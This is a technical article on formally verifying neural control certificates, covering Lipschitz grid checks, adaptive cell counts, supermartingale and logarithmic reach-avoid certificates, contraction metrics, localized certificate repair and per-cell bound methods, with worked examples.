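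The method saves checks by avoiding the area around points with large values. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) proves this in any dimension. In our setting, this means that if a checked value exceeds m by Δ, every later check is at least Δ/L from that point. This is because h is at most m at the next chosen point, since h never exceeds g, while h equals m + Δ at the old point. Since h has Lipschitz bound L, the two points must be at least Δ/L apart.

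In one dimension, no method can do much better than Piyavskii's. Hansen, Jaumard and Lu (1991) show in *On the Number of Iterations of Piyavskii's Global Optimization Algorithm* that if the best possible method takes n iterations to bound the optimum to within ε, Piyavskii's takes at most 2n + 1.

In higher dimensions, finding the lowest point of h becomes hard. It resembles computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to the nearest of a set of points, and Bouttier and colleagues note that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the dimension. A method that halves cells avoids the problem because it only compares the value at each centre with the size of the cell. It may use more evaluations, but each one needs very little extra computation. Evaluating g is quick for a neural certificate, so I expect halving to be the better choice in all but the smallest dimensions.

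### A formula for the number of checks

How many evaluations does the best possible method need for a particular function? Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, answer this almost completely. To find a maximum of f and prove that it is correct to within ε, the number of evaluations is nearly proportional to

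∫ dx/(max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ, with the integral over K.

Hansen and colleagues proved an upper bound of this form for d = 1 in 1991 and thought it would be difficult to extend to more dimensions. The integrand is large where f is close to its maximum, so most of the evaluations fall in these regions. The theorem holds for each function separately, and knowing f in advance would not help, because the algorithm would still have to rule out every other function that fits the values it has checked.

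For a slack function g with minimum m, we set f = −g, and the denominator becomes (g(x) − m + ε)ᵈ. Knowing the minimum to within ε = m/2 is enough to prove that g is positive. For this ε, g(x) − m + ε lies between g(x)/2 and g(x), so the integral equals the integral of 1/g(x)ᵈ up to a factor of 2ᵈ.

For positivity alone, we can derive limits directly by comparing volumes. In the maximum norm, a check that returns v clears a cube of volume (2v/L)ᵈ, which suggests that the number of checks is about

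I = ∫ (L/2g(x))ᵈ dx.

When g equals m everywhere, this is the grid formula (sL/2m)ᵈ.

For the lower limit, let κ be the ratio of g's exact Lipschitz constant to the known bound L. Within the cube cleared by a value v, g is at least (1 − κ)v, so the cube contributes at most 1/(1 − κ)ᵈ to I. The cubes must cover K, so any proof needs at least (1 − κ)ᵈ I checks.

For the upper limit, suppose we start with one cube and keep halving failing cells along each side until every cell passes. A failing cell of half-width w has a value of at most Lw at its centre, so g is at most 2Lw throughout it. Each of its 2ᵈ parts has volume wᵈ and so contributes at least 1/4ᵈ to I. Unless the starting cube passes immediately, we therefore end with at most 4ᵈ I passing cells. Including the failed checks less than doubles the total.

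In the example on [−1, 1], I is 2 ln 51, or about 7.9, and κ is ½. So every proof needs at least 4 checks, and halving ends with at most 31 passing cells. It actually ended with 12. If g had been 0.01 everywhere, the value of I would have been 100.

These limits are far apart in high dimensions, since 4ᵈ is already 4,096 for d = 6. The constants in the theorem of Bachoc and colleagues are even further apart. Their lower bound contains the factor 2⁻²⁻⁷ᵈ, which is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 6, and they say that removing the exponential dependence on d would be very challenging. The integral helps predict how the work grows as the margin shrinks, but a trial run is a better guide to whether a check will take an hour or a week.

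### How the shape of the slack affects the work

Bouttier and colleagues distinguish functions by how quickly their values change away from the optimum. If g rises in proportion to the distance from its minimizer, as |x| does, the number of checks grows like log(1/m). If g rises with the square of the distance, the number grows like 1/m^(d/2), and if g is flat, it grows like 1/m^d.

In six dimensions, making the margin 100 times smaller, with nothing else changed, multiplies the number of checks by about 10¹² if the slack is flat and by about 10⁶ if it grows quadratically away from its minimum. If the slack grows linearly, the smaller margin adds only a roughly constant number of checks. A smooth slack function with its minimum inside K has zero gradient there, so it grows at most quadratically near that point.

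Flat functions are the hardest to certify. As Bachoc and colleagues point out, one evaluation finds the minimum of a constant function, but proving that it is the minimum takes about (L/ε)ᵈ evaluations, because there could be a narrow dip anywhere between the points checked. If the training loss is zero wherever the slack exceeds a target, training may leave g barely above the target over much of K, which is the shape that takes the most evaluations to verify. A loss that rewards extra slack where it is easy to obtain could reduce that number, provided L doesn't rise with the slack.

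A loose Lipschitz bound also increases the number of evaluations more sharply in higher dimensions. For a fixed function of d variables, Bachoc and colleagues find that this number grows like Lᵈ as the known bound L increases. Adaptive checking can't avoid this growth, because a larger L shrinks the ball that each check certifies.

If L is instead the exact Lipschitz constant, the factor (1 − κ)ᵈ is zero and the lower limit is uninformative. Very few checks may then be enough. In the example on [−1, 1], the exact constant is ½. With this value, checks at −1 and 1 each clear a distance of 1.02, so these two checks replace the nine. In any dimension, the function g(x) = m + L(1 − ‖x‖) on the unit ball needs only one check at the centre, where its value m + L clears a radius of 1 + m/L. Bachoc and colleagues give a similar example with two evaluations, but they consider exact knowledge of the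 constant unrealistic and don't expect such savings for every function.

### Sampling a system with unknown equations

When a system's equations are unknown, each check may require a measurement or a simulator run, so the number of samples matters even more. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) trains one network to approximate the dynamics and another to serve as the Lyapunov function. An SMT solver, a program that searches for a counterexample to a set of formulas, checks the Lyapunov conditions for the approximated dynamics. Lipschitz bounds then extend the result to the real system.

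In a test with a path-following vehicle, the Lipschitz bounds are 45 for the real dynamics and 108 for the network, so their difference has a Lipschitz bound of 153. The network's error is at most 0.007 at the samples, and every point is within 0.0001 of a sample, so the error is at most 0.007 + 0.0153 = 0.0223 everywhere. The gradient of V has length at most 4.43, so V's rate of decrease under the real dynamics differs from its rate under the network by less than 0.1. The solver requires V to fall at a rate of at least 0.1 under the network, so V also falls under the real dynamics. The samples must be dense, because a distance of 0.001 would raise the error bound to 0.16.

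The same paper used 9 million samples for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. The samples cover a square of side 3, so on an even grid they would be 0.001 apart. The method has been applied only to low-dimensional systems.

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga need far fewer samples in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025). They divide the state space into regions and try to prove the decrease of V in each region from the samples they already have. They take another sample only where the proof fails, an approach they call lazy sampling. They also use several samples per region, because the nearest sample doesn't always give the best bound. In the nine-point example, the check nearest to x = 0.65 is at 0.48 and proves that g(0.65) is at least 0.08, while the check at 1 proves that it is at least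 0.16. Hsieh and colleagues show that their regional conditions can prove the decrease whenever a sufficiently dense uniform set of samples can.

In their experiments, Hsieh and colleagues prove the stability of systems with two and three state variables from a few thousand samples. In the best case, they need less than 0.01 per cent as many samples as an earlier method for systems with unknown equations. Lazy sampling accounts for only part of the difference. They also use separate Lipschitz bounds for different regions, and they don't need to train an accurate model of the dynamics, which was one purpose of the earlier method's 9 million samples.

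Adaptive sampling avoids unnecessary checks where the slack is large, but it still needs many checks where the slack is small and L is very large. If L were 10,000, even a slack of 1 would certify a radius of only 0.0001.

*Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016) already used local bounds. It gives each sample its own coefficients for how much the function can change nearby, where an earlier method used one number for all samples. A program can therefore verify each sample independently and split the work across many processors.

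### Counting cells near the rest state

Local bounds make a much larger difference near a rest state, because the Lyapunov decrease and its slope both tend to zero there. For example, suppose the pendulum's decrease slack is g = θ² + ω² on the square with θ and ω between −1 and 1. We leave out a smaller square of half-width ρ around upright rest (a ball of radius ρ in the maximum norm). The margin is then ρ², and L is 4 over the whole square.

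A uniform grid needs cells of half-width below ρ²/4, so the number of cells grows like 1/ρ⁴. In d dimensions it grows like 1/ρ²ᵈ.

Adaptive cells need fewer checks, even with the same global L. At distance t from rest, a check returns t² and clears a radius of t²/4, so cells can be larger farther out. The shell between distances t and t + dt has volume proportional to tᵈ⁻¹dt, and each check clears a volume proportional to t²ᵈ. The number of checks is therefore proportional to the integral of 1/tᵈ⁺¹ from ρ to 1, which grows like 1/ρᵈ.

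But L = 4 is a loose bound near the rest state, where the slope of g is only about 2t. If we use a local Lipschitz bound proportional to t, each check clears a radius proportional to t²/t = t. The integrand is now proportional to 1/t, so the number of checks grows like log(1/ρ).

We can build such a set of cells explicitly. Cover the square of half-width 3ρ with a 9 by 9 grid of cells, each with half-width u = ρ/3, and remove the middle 3 by 3 block, which is the excluded square. This leaves a layer of 72 cells. Their centres are at (2iu, 2ju) for whole numbers i and j from −4 to 4. At such a centre, g is 4u²(i² + j²). Within the cell, the maximum-norm Lipschitz constant is 4u(|i| + |j| + 1). The cell passes if the value at its centre exceeds this constant times u, which simplifies to

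i² + j² > |i| + |j| + 1.

This is true whenever |i| or |j| is at least 2, so all 72 cells pass. The condition doesn't contain ρ, so the same pattern works at every scale. A second layer, three times as large, covers the ring from 3ρ to 9ρ with another 72 cells.

| Excluded half-width ρ | Uniform grid, L = 4 | Adaptive cells, L = 4 | Layers with local bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | about 800 | 144 |
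| 1/81 | 6.9 × 10⁸ | about 67,000 | 288 |
| 1/729 | 4.5 × 10¹² | about 5.5 million | 432 |

The adaptive column gives the integral I, and a real program would need several times that many cells. The other columns give actual cell counts. Each time ρ is divided by nine, the number of cells grows by a factor of 6,561 in the uniform grid and 81 in the adaptive one, while the layered one gains 144 cells.

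*Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses such layers for a related type of certificate. With k layers in d dimensions, its method starts with on the order of k·3ᵈ cells, whereas a uniform grid with spacing ε over a region of radius R would need about (R/ε)ᵈ. It then splits each cell that fails into 3ᵈ smaller ones. The layers avoid the need for a fine uniform grid near the rest state, but the number of cells per layer still grows exponentially with the dimension.

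For a neural certificate, the logarithmic count requires a local bound on the slope of the slack that shrinks in proportion to the distance from the rest state. A product of layer norms is the same everywhere, so it gives no better bound near the rest state than at the edge of the region. The verifier has to bound the slope separately on each cell, tightly enough to reflect the cancellation that makes the slope vanish at rest.

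## How has the method been used to certify neural controllers?

Grid checks with a Lipschitz bound have certified neural controllers for small simulated systems, most with two state variables. For one noisy pendulum, a program could at first prove an 80 per cent probability of success within half an hour. With a new kind of certificate and tighter Lipschitz bounds, it could prove 99.9999 per cent in the same time.

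### From Lyapunov functions to supermartingales

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues checked the decrease of a Lyapunov function on a grid, for systems with partly known equations. A year later, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause used a neural network as the Lyapunov function. They trained it to satisfy the decrease condition at as many grid points as possible and then verified the result. Chang, Roohi and Gao, and later Abate and colleagues, added the violations they found to the training data, which gave the learner-verifier loop its present form.

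All of these methods are for systems without random disturbances. According to Lechner and colleagues, the few automated methods for random systems proved weaker kinds of stability, and either replaced the continuous system with a finite one or made other restrictive assumptions. Control theory has a Lyapunov function for random systems, but it must equal zero throughout the target set, which a trained network will hardly ever do exactly. Lechner and colleagues therefore borrowed the supermartingale certificate from computer science, which can take any non-negative value on the target. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan had used it in 2013 to prove that programs with random steps terminate.

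### One round of the loop

In the experiments of Lechner and colleagues, the controller is a finished network and only the certificate V changes. The loop works as follows:

1. Choose grid points so that every state outside the target is within a 1-norm distance τ of one of them. The distance τ is the mesh. For each grid point, simulate N random next states.
2. Train V to minimise a loss. At each grid point, the loss is the amount by which the average of V over the simulated next states exceeds V(x) − τK, or zero if it doesn't exceed it.
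3. Compute a Lipschitz bound L_V for the trained network. From it, compute K, the composite bound on the decrease condition.
4. At each grid point, compute a guaranteed upper bound on E[V(x⁺)] and test whether it is less than V(x) − τK.
5. If every point passes, stop, because the certificate is valid. Otherwise simulate N more next states for each failing point and go back to step 2. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

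The learner quickly estimates the expected value from simulated next states, but an estimate isn't a proof, so the verifier computes an upper bound by dividing the possible disturbances into cells. Suppose the next state is 0.5 + ω, with ω uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, and V(x) = x². The true expected value of V is about 0.263. With all the noise in one cell, the bound is the largest possible value, 0.49. Averaging the largest values in four equal cells gives 0.315, and using forty cells gives 0.268. In a test on 100 random states of a pendulum, Lechner and colleagues found that their bounds were tight even with a modest number of cells.

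A candidate that passes in training can still fail in step 4, because these bounds are slightly too high and the simulated averages may be too low. To leave a margin for these errors, Lechner and colleagues use τ = 0.1 in the training loss, while the verifier's mesh is 0.01 or finer. For the same network, the training loss therefore requires at least ten times the decrease that the verifier does.

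In Badings and colleagues' version of the loop, the learner trains on newly drawn random states and on violations from earlier rounds, which it keeps in fixed-size lists. When the verifier splits a failing cell, it uses the slack to choose the size of the new cells. If the slack at a cell's centre is s, a cell of radius s/K would be roughly small enough. The program aims for 0.8s/K because the slack may be lower at neighbouring points.

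The learner also adjusts the controller along with the certificate, so the final proof covers the adjusted controller, which may differ from the one the user supplied.

### Why a Lipschitz penalty needs a required decrease

The check becomes easier if the network is less steep, so Lechner and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when L_V exceeds a threshold, the value at which the required decrease τK reaches a preset number. The printed formula reverses the two terms of the difference, so it penalises networks for being too flat. Their Theorem 4 requires the penalty to be zero below the threshold, which confirms the intended order.

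A penalty on steepness can't by itself make a certificate easier to check, because rescaling V leaves m/L unchanged. If training required only that V decrease at every grid point, it could reduce the penalty by scaling V down until V was almost constant, and the check would still fail.

If V must instead fall by a fixed amount, say 0.1, scaling V down violates the requirement. Training can then reduce L_V only by changing the shape of V, and any such reduction raises the guaranteed ratio of decrease to L_V.

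The required decrease τK doesn't quite do this, because K is proportional to L_V. A network whose weights are all zero has K = 0, so the loss requires no decrease and the network gets a perfect score. But it fails the verifier's test, which is a strict inequality. Badings and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the required decrease. Their certificates also have a fixed scale, because V must be low at the starting states and high at the unsafe ones.

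### Two noisy systems

Lechner and colleagues tested the loop on two simulated systems with two state variables each. One is a linear system with its control input clipped to between −1 and 1, and the other is an inverted pendulum with random noise in its angle and velocity. For each system, they used reinforcement learning to train a controller with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units while keeping its Lipschitz constant low. The certificate has one hidden layer of 128 units.

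| System | Rounds | Verifier's mesh τ | Least possible number of grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.002 | 52,500 | 559 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.01 | 2,100 | 176 seconds |

The fourth column follows from two areas. The part of the region (1-norm at most 0.5) outside the target (1-norm at most 0.2) has area 0.42, and the states within 1-norm distance τ of a grid point form a diamond of area 2τ².

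The loop found a valid certificate for each system. Assuming that the system stays in the region and cannot leave its target, the certificate proves that it reaches the target with probability 1 from every state in the region. For the pendulum, Lechner and colleagues computed ε and used it to bound the average time to reach the target from each starting state.

### Reach-avoid certificates

Arriving with certainty isn't enough if the system can hit an obstacle on the way. For reach-avoid specifications with a required probability p, Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee introduced a neural certificate in 2023. It is a continuous function V that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

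- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- For a single ε > 0, E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) < 1/(1 − p).

These conditions resemble the continuous-time conditions of Kong and colleagues, with 1/(1 − p) in place of β. Badings and colleagues give a short proof that the conditions are sufficient. They follow the system until it reaches the target or V reaches the threshold 1/(1 − p). The arrival-time argument shows that one of the two happens with probability 1.

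The expected value of V at that moment is at most 1, because V started at no more than 1 and has fallen on average. Let q be the probability that V has reached the threshold. Since V is never negative, its expected value is at least q/(1 − p), so q ≤ 1 − p. With probability at least p, then, the system has reached the target while V was below the threshold. It cannot have visited an unsafe state before that, because V is at least the threshold at every unsafe state.

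### The least possible Lipschitz constant

Let D be the 1-norm distance between the nearest starting and unsafe states. V must rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p) over this distance, so

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1)/D.

For p = 0.999999 and D = 0.5, L_V must be at least 1,999,998.

At the starting states, such a steep certificate needs an extremely fine grid. V lies between 0 and 1 there, so its expected value can't fall by more than 1 in a step. If the controlled system neither stretches nor shrinks distances, the verifier's K equals L_V, and the mesh must be finer than 5 × 10⁻⁷. A set of starting states measuring 0.1 by 0.1 would then need at least 20 billion grid points.

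Badings and colleagues train the network to represent W = log V instead. The first two conditions become W ≤ 0 at the starting states and W ≥ log(1/(1 − p)) at the unsafe ones, so the limit falls to

L_W ≥ log(1/(1 − p))/D.

| Probability p | Least L_V for D = 0.5 | Least L_W for D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 38 | 6.0 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 9.2 |
| 0.9999 | 19,998 | 18.4 |
| 0.999999 | 1,999,998 | 27.6 |

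Going from 99 to 99.9999 per cent multiplies the least possible L_V by about 10,000 but only triples the least possible L_W. At 99.9999 per cent, taking the logarithm makes the least possible constant about 72,000 times smaller.

The third condition becomes

log E[exp W(x⁺)] ≤ W(x) − ε.

By Jensen's inequality, the left side is at least E[W(x⁺)], so this condition is harder to satisfy than a decrease in the expected value of W. For example, suppose W rises by 1 or falls by 1.2 with equal probability. On average it falls by 0.1, but the left side exceeds W(x) by 0.41, so the condition fails. Badings and colleagues write that Jensen's inequality makes the condition easier to satisfy. This must be a slip, because in the next sentence they treat the effect as a disadvantage that the lower threshold outweighs.

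### How the logarithm helps the grid test

The function exp(W) is still a reach-avoid certificate of the original kind and is as steep as before. The logarithmic test is easier to pass because it doesn't apply the steepest slope of exp(W) to every cell.

Let x̃ be a checked point and x any other point in its cell. Let K now be the Lipschitz bound for W at the next state, with the disturbance held fixed. Moving from x̃ to x raises W at the next state by at most τK, whatever the disturbance. This multiplies exp(W) by at most e^(τK), and since that factor doesn't depend on the disturbance, we can take it out of the expected value:

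E[exp W(x⁺)] ≤ e^(τK) E[exp W(x̃⁺)].

Let W_LB be a lower bound on W over the cell. If log E[exp W(x̃⁺)] < W_LB − τK at the checked point, the right side is below exp(W_LB), which is at most exp W(x) for every x in the cell. This single check therefore proves the decrease throughout the cell.

The older test would use a Lipschitz bound for exp(W) itself. Below the threshold, exp(W) is at most 1/(1 − p) times as steep as W, so the bound is K′ = K/(1 − p). The test requires E[exp W(x̃⁺)] < exp(W_LB) − τK′.

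Badings and colleagues compare the two tests for p = 0.9999 and W_LB = 5. If K = 20, then K′ = 200,000. With a mesh of 0.001, the logarithmic test requires the expected value of exp(W) at the next state to be less than exp(5 − 0.02) = 145.5. The older test requires it to be less than 148.4 − 200 = −51.6, which is impossible because exp(W) is positive. To raise this limit to 145.5, the older test needs a mesh of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 68 times finer in each direction and requires about 4,600 times as many cells in two dimensions.

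The paper gives K′ = 20 and doesn't state the mesh. But with that value the older test would need a mesh of 0.15, not the printed 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the example must mean K = 20.

The logarithm helps most around the starting states, where the older test is hardest to pass. When τK is small, the older test needs a mesh finer by a factor of about 1/((1 − p)V), which is the threshold 1/(1 − p) divided by the certificate's value V = exp(W). In the example, this factor is 10,000/148, or about 67. It would be 10,000 at a starting state where V = 1, and it approaches 1 as V nears the threshold.

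### Where the proof obtains one ε

For an ordinary certificate, the single ε is the smallest surplus over the checked points, as in Appendix B.3 of the paper by Badings and colleagues. A logarithmic certificate also needs the extreme value theorem, and Appendix B.5 gives a formula for its ε.

Let ε′ be the smallest surplus in the logarithmic test. With V = exp(W), the argument for the grid test then gives

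E[V(x⁺)] ≤ e^(−ε′) V(x).

If v is the minimum of W on the state space, V is at least e^v everywhere, so it falls by at least

ε = e^v(1 − e^(−ε′)).

This ε can be tiny. In the four certificates that Badings and colleagues plot, W ranges from −20 to 75. If v = −20 and ε′ = 0.01, then ε is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and the usual bound V(x₀)/ε on the average number of steps is about 50 billion.

The tiny ε is enough to prove that, with probability 1, the system reaches the target or V reaches the threshold, but W gives a much better bound on how long this takes. By Jensen's inequality, W falls by at least ε′ per step on average, and W − v is never negative. The arrival-time argument therefore bounds the average number of steps by (W(x₀) − v)/ε′, which is at most 20/0.01 = 2,000.

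### Experiments with high probabilities

Badings and colleagues tested four versions of the verifier to separate the effect of the logarithm from that of the tighter Lipschitz bounds they get from weighted norms and averaged activations. One version uses both improvements, two use one each, and the last uses neither. The last version follows the earlier method of Žikelić and colleagues, but Badings's group wrote their own implementation so that all four could run on the same computer.

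The main tests use four systems with two state variables: a linear system, the same system with a harder arrangement of unsafe sets, a pendulum, and a collision-avoidance task. The controller and the certificate each have three hidden layers of 128 units. For each system and each of seven probabilities, every version ran with ten random seeds and a 30-minute limit. A case counted as a failure if three or more of the ten runs timed out, so a success can include one or two timeouts.

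| System | Both improvements | Logarithm only | Tighter Lipschitz bounds only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Linear, harder arrangement | 99.9999% | 99% | none | none |
| Pendulum | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 90% | 80% |
| Collision avoidance | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99% | 80% |

The table gives the highest probability at which each version succeeded. The logarithm has the larger effect, as expected from the limits on L_V and L_W. On the harder arrangement, neither improvement alone raised the probability above 99 per cent.

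With both improvements, the average time at 99.9999 per cent was 42 seconds for the linear system and 137 seconds each for the pendulum and collision avoidance. The harder arrangement took 175 seconds, and one of its ten runs timed out. Higher probabilities required little extra time. For the pendulum, going from 80 to 99.9999 per cent made the permitted probability of failure 200,000 times smaller but raised the time only from 77 to 137 seconds. Without either improvement, the pendulum took 721 seconds even at 80 per cent.

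For these tests, Badings and colleagues had trained the initial controllers with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants. They also tried controllers from four standard reinforcement-learning programs without such a penalty, each trained for 10,000, 100,000 or a million steps. Most of these cases succeeded at 99.9999 per cent, but neither of the two choices of training settings worked for every system. One failed in 5 of the 12 pendulum cases, while the other succeeded in all 12 but failed in several cases on the harder linear arrangement and in collision avoidance. Controllers trained for longer tended to take longer to verify, possibly because training that only maximises reward often produces steeper controllers.

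The results are weaker with more state variables. For a linear system with three state variables, the version with both improvements proved a probability of 99.9999 per cent in about 450 seconds. For a planar robot, also with three, it proved 99.99 per cent in nine of ten runs and timed out in the other, but it failed at 99.9999 per cent. The other three versions didn't certify the robot even at 80 per cent. In a preliminary test on a system with four state variables, the program proved probabilities of up to 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but only for 5 of the 10 seeds. The logarithm reduces L but doesn't change how fast the number of cells grows with the dimension.

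### Contraction metrics

Preciado applies the loop to contraction metrics, which certify that nearby trajectories converge. The system is fixed and the loop trains only the metric, so any controller must already be part of the equations. A metric assigns to each state x a matrix M(x) that determines how to measure small distances there. If A(x) is the matrix of slopes of the system's velocity and Ṁ is the rate of change of M along the motion, the condition for contraction at rate λ is that

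C = Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. The slack is minus the largest eigenvalue of C. Trajectories a finite distance apart also converge if a curve joining them stays in the region as it moves with the system.

To stop training from reducing the loss by rescaling M, Preciado divides the slack by the sum of M's diagonal entries, so multiplying M by 10 leaves the loss unchanged. He also raises the slack that training requires to slightly more than the verifier's last value of Lr. These changes address the two training failures described earlier, but in matched tests with polynomial metrics, neither led to more certified metrics within the computing time allowed. Some failed candidates passed when the check was allowed more refinement, so they had failed because the check was too coarse.

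His main test system has the equations ẋ₁ = −x₁ and ẋ₂ = −x₂ + x₁², on the square from −2 to 2 in each direction, with target rate 0.4. Ordinary Euclidean distance fails the condition wherever |x₁| exceeds 0.6. But the metric doesn't have to be a network, or even vary with the state. We can give squared differences in x₁ a constant weight of 12, so that M has diagonal entries 12 and 1. Then

C = (−14.4, 2x₁; 2x₁, −1.2),

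whose largest eigenvalue over the whole square is about −0.082. Preciado reports the same for his own experiments: constant metrics certify both this system and the smallest region of a power-grid-style swing model. Successes on these two problems are therefore no evidence that neural metrics are needed.

The paper also shows what a proven margin is worth. Suppose the slack is at least η everywhere and no eigenvalue of M exceeds b. Then the unused slack covers an additional term (η/b)M in the condition, and the system contracts at the faster rate

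λ′ = λ + η/(2b).

In the example, η = 0.082 and b = 12, so the proven rate rises from 0.4 to 0.403. The exact rate for this metric is about 0.423.

A margin can also absorb errors in the system's equations. Suppose the true velocity differs from the model by at most δ₀ and the matrix of slopes differs by at most δ₁. Let μ₁ be a bound on how fast M changes from state to state. The certificate also holds for the true system if

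η > μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁.

The constant metric in the example has μ₁ = 0, so a velocity error of any size is harmless if its slope is less than about 0.0034. An engineer who estimates the equations from data therefore needs to bound the error in their slopes, which is harder than bounding the error in their values.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A certificate is valid only for the unsafe set it was checked against. If a new obstacle appears after deployment, the old certificate may assign it a safe value, and retraining everything may take too long. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the certificate only in a box around the obstacle. The method is intended for machines such as mining or inspection vehicles, which work in the same surroundings for a long time and meet occasional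 but lasting changes.

Their systems move in steps without random disturbances. As usual, the barrier function B is at most zero at the starting states and positive at the unsafe states. At every state x outside the unsafe set, the next state x⁺ must satisfy B(x⁺) ≤ λB(x) for a constant λ between 0 and 1, so once B is at most zero, it stays at most zero. Inside the box, a second barrier function B_new must satisfy the same kind of conditions for the new obstacle, with its own constant λ′.

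The two functions must also agree when the system crosses the edge of the box. Lv and colleagues multiply B_new by a positive number α and prove that the whole system is safe under two further conditions:

- On entry, the highest value of αB_new just after crossing is at most λ times the lowest value of B just before.
- On exit, the highest value of B just after crossing is at most λ′ times the lowest value of αB_new just before.

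Suppose λ = λ′ = 0.5. If B can be as low as −2 before entry and B_new is at most −0.5 after it, the first condition requires α ≥ 2. If B_new can be as low as −0.4 before exit and B is at most −0.6 after it, the second requires α ≤ 3. Any α between 2 and 3 works. If no α met both conditions, this proof would fail, but the system might still be safe, because safety only requires the values after each crossing to be at most zero. If the system can also start inside the box, B_new must be at most zero at those starting states too.

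The program first keeps the controller and tries to repair the certificate with a linear program that reuses what the old network has learned. If this fails, it adjusts the controller and certificate together. If that also fails, it retrains both, but only within the box. The program again checks the barrier conditions on a finite grid and uses Lipschitz continuity to extend them to every state in the box. It then computes which states can cross the edge and checks the two crossing conditions.

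Lv and colleagues tested the method on four systems with five new obstacles. It restored a valid certificate in every case, in tens of seconds on average. In the minority of cases where retraining from scratch also succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired controllers received 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the original ones, which did not have to avoid the new obstacles.

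## When do bounds on each cell do better than one Lipschitz bound?

A Lipschitz bound L for a whole region must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in it. In a grid check, every cell of half-width w therefore needs a slack of more than Lw at its centre, even where the function is almost flat. A verifier that uses the network's weights can instead compute a lower bound on the slack over each cell. This takes more computation per cell, but one large cell can then replace hundreds of small ones.

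A single bound for a whole region can be loose in parts of it. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) bound the gradient of a learned Lyapunov function by about 600 on a ball of radius R = 3, and they call this bound conservative. The 600 comes from the term 2 × 100 × R in their formula, which falls to 6 when R = 0.03. A check that uses 600 everywhere therefore allows for slopes a hundred times too steep near the rest state.

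### Four bounds on one cell

Suppose the certificate is the earlier network N(x) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2 ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), and that it must exceed 1 at every unsafe state. Suppose also that all states in the cell with centre (0.25, 0.8) and half-width 0.1 are unsafe. At the centre, N = 0.2 + 2 × 0.55 = 1.3.

**Global Lipschitz bound.** In the maximum norm, the exact Lipschitz constant of N is 5, from the piece with gradient (4, −1). So N is at least 1.3 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.8 on the cell. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants in this norm is 15, which gives a lower bound of only −0.2.

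**Local gradient bound.** Over the cell, the first unit's input lies between −0.3 and 0.7, and the second unit's input lies between 0.35 and 0.75. The second unit is always on, so only the gradients (−2, 2) and (2, 1) occur. The steepest piece of N lies outside the cell, so 4 is a valid local Lipschitz bound, and N is at least 0.9 on the cell.

**Interval bound propagation.** The first unit's output is at least 0 and the second's is at least 0.35, so N is at least 0 + 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. This bound is lower than N's true minimum because the two units can't both reach their minimum at the same point. The second unit's output is smallest at the corner (0.35, 0.7), where the first unit's output is 0.7.

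**Linear relaxation.** This method replaces each activation by a straight line on the safe side of it. For an input that can have either sign, ReLU(z) ≥ az for any slope a between 0 and 1. With a = ½ for the first unit,

N(x) ≥ ½(4x₁ − x₂) + 2(−x₁ + x₂) = 1.5x₂.

The effects of x₁ on the two units cancel before we take any minimum. Since x₂ is at least 0.7, N is at least 1.05. This proves the condition on this cell, which the other three bounds could not do.

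The true minimum is also 1.05, reached at (0.175, 0.7), but linear relaxation isn't always exact. If a unit has a negative output weight, we need a line above ReLU instead of below it. On the interval from −0.3 to 0.7, the lowest such line is 0.7(z + 0.3), which is 0.21 too high at z = 0. These errors accumulate in deep networks.

### Large cells and small cells

The four methods rank differently on other cells. The third column below covers the whole square [−1, 1]². The last column covers a small cell on which both units stay on, and shows how far each bound falls below the value at the centre.

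| Method | Bound on the cell above | Bound on the whole square | Drop on a small cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz bound | 0.8 | −5 | 5w |
| Local gradient bound | 0.9 | −5 | 3w |
| Interval bound propagation | 0.7 | 0 | 9w |
| Linear relaxation | 1.05 | 0 | 3w |
| True minimum | 1.05 | 0 | 3w |

On large cells, interval bounds beat both slope-based bounds because they use the fact that ReLU is never negative. A single interval check over the square proves that N + 0.5 is at least 0.5. The grid needed 1,681 checks to prove that this function is positive when it used the layer product as its Lipschitz bound. Linear relaxation does equally well here if both slopes are set to 0, but a poor choice of slopes gives a negative bound.

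On small cells, interval bounds are the worst of the four because they ignore cancellation between terms. Cancellation matters for a decrease condition, which subtracts two values of the same function. For the earlier system x⁺ = (x + 1)/2, interval bounds treat the two terms separately and overestimate the drop by a factor of three, as the composite Lipschitz formula does. Linear relaxation keeps both terms as functions of x and gives the exact drop.

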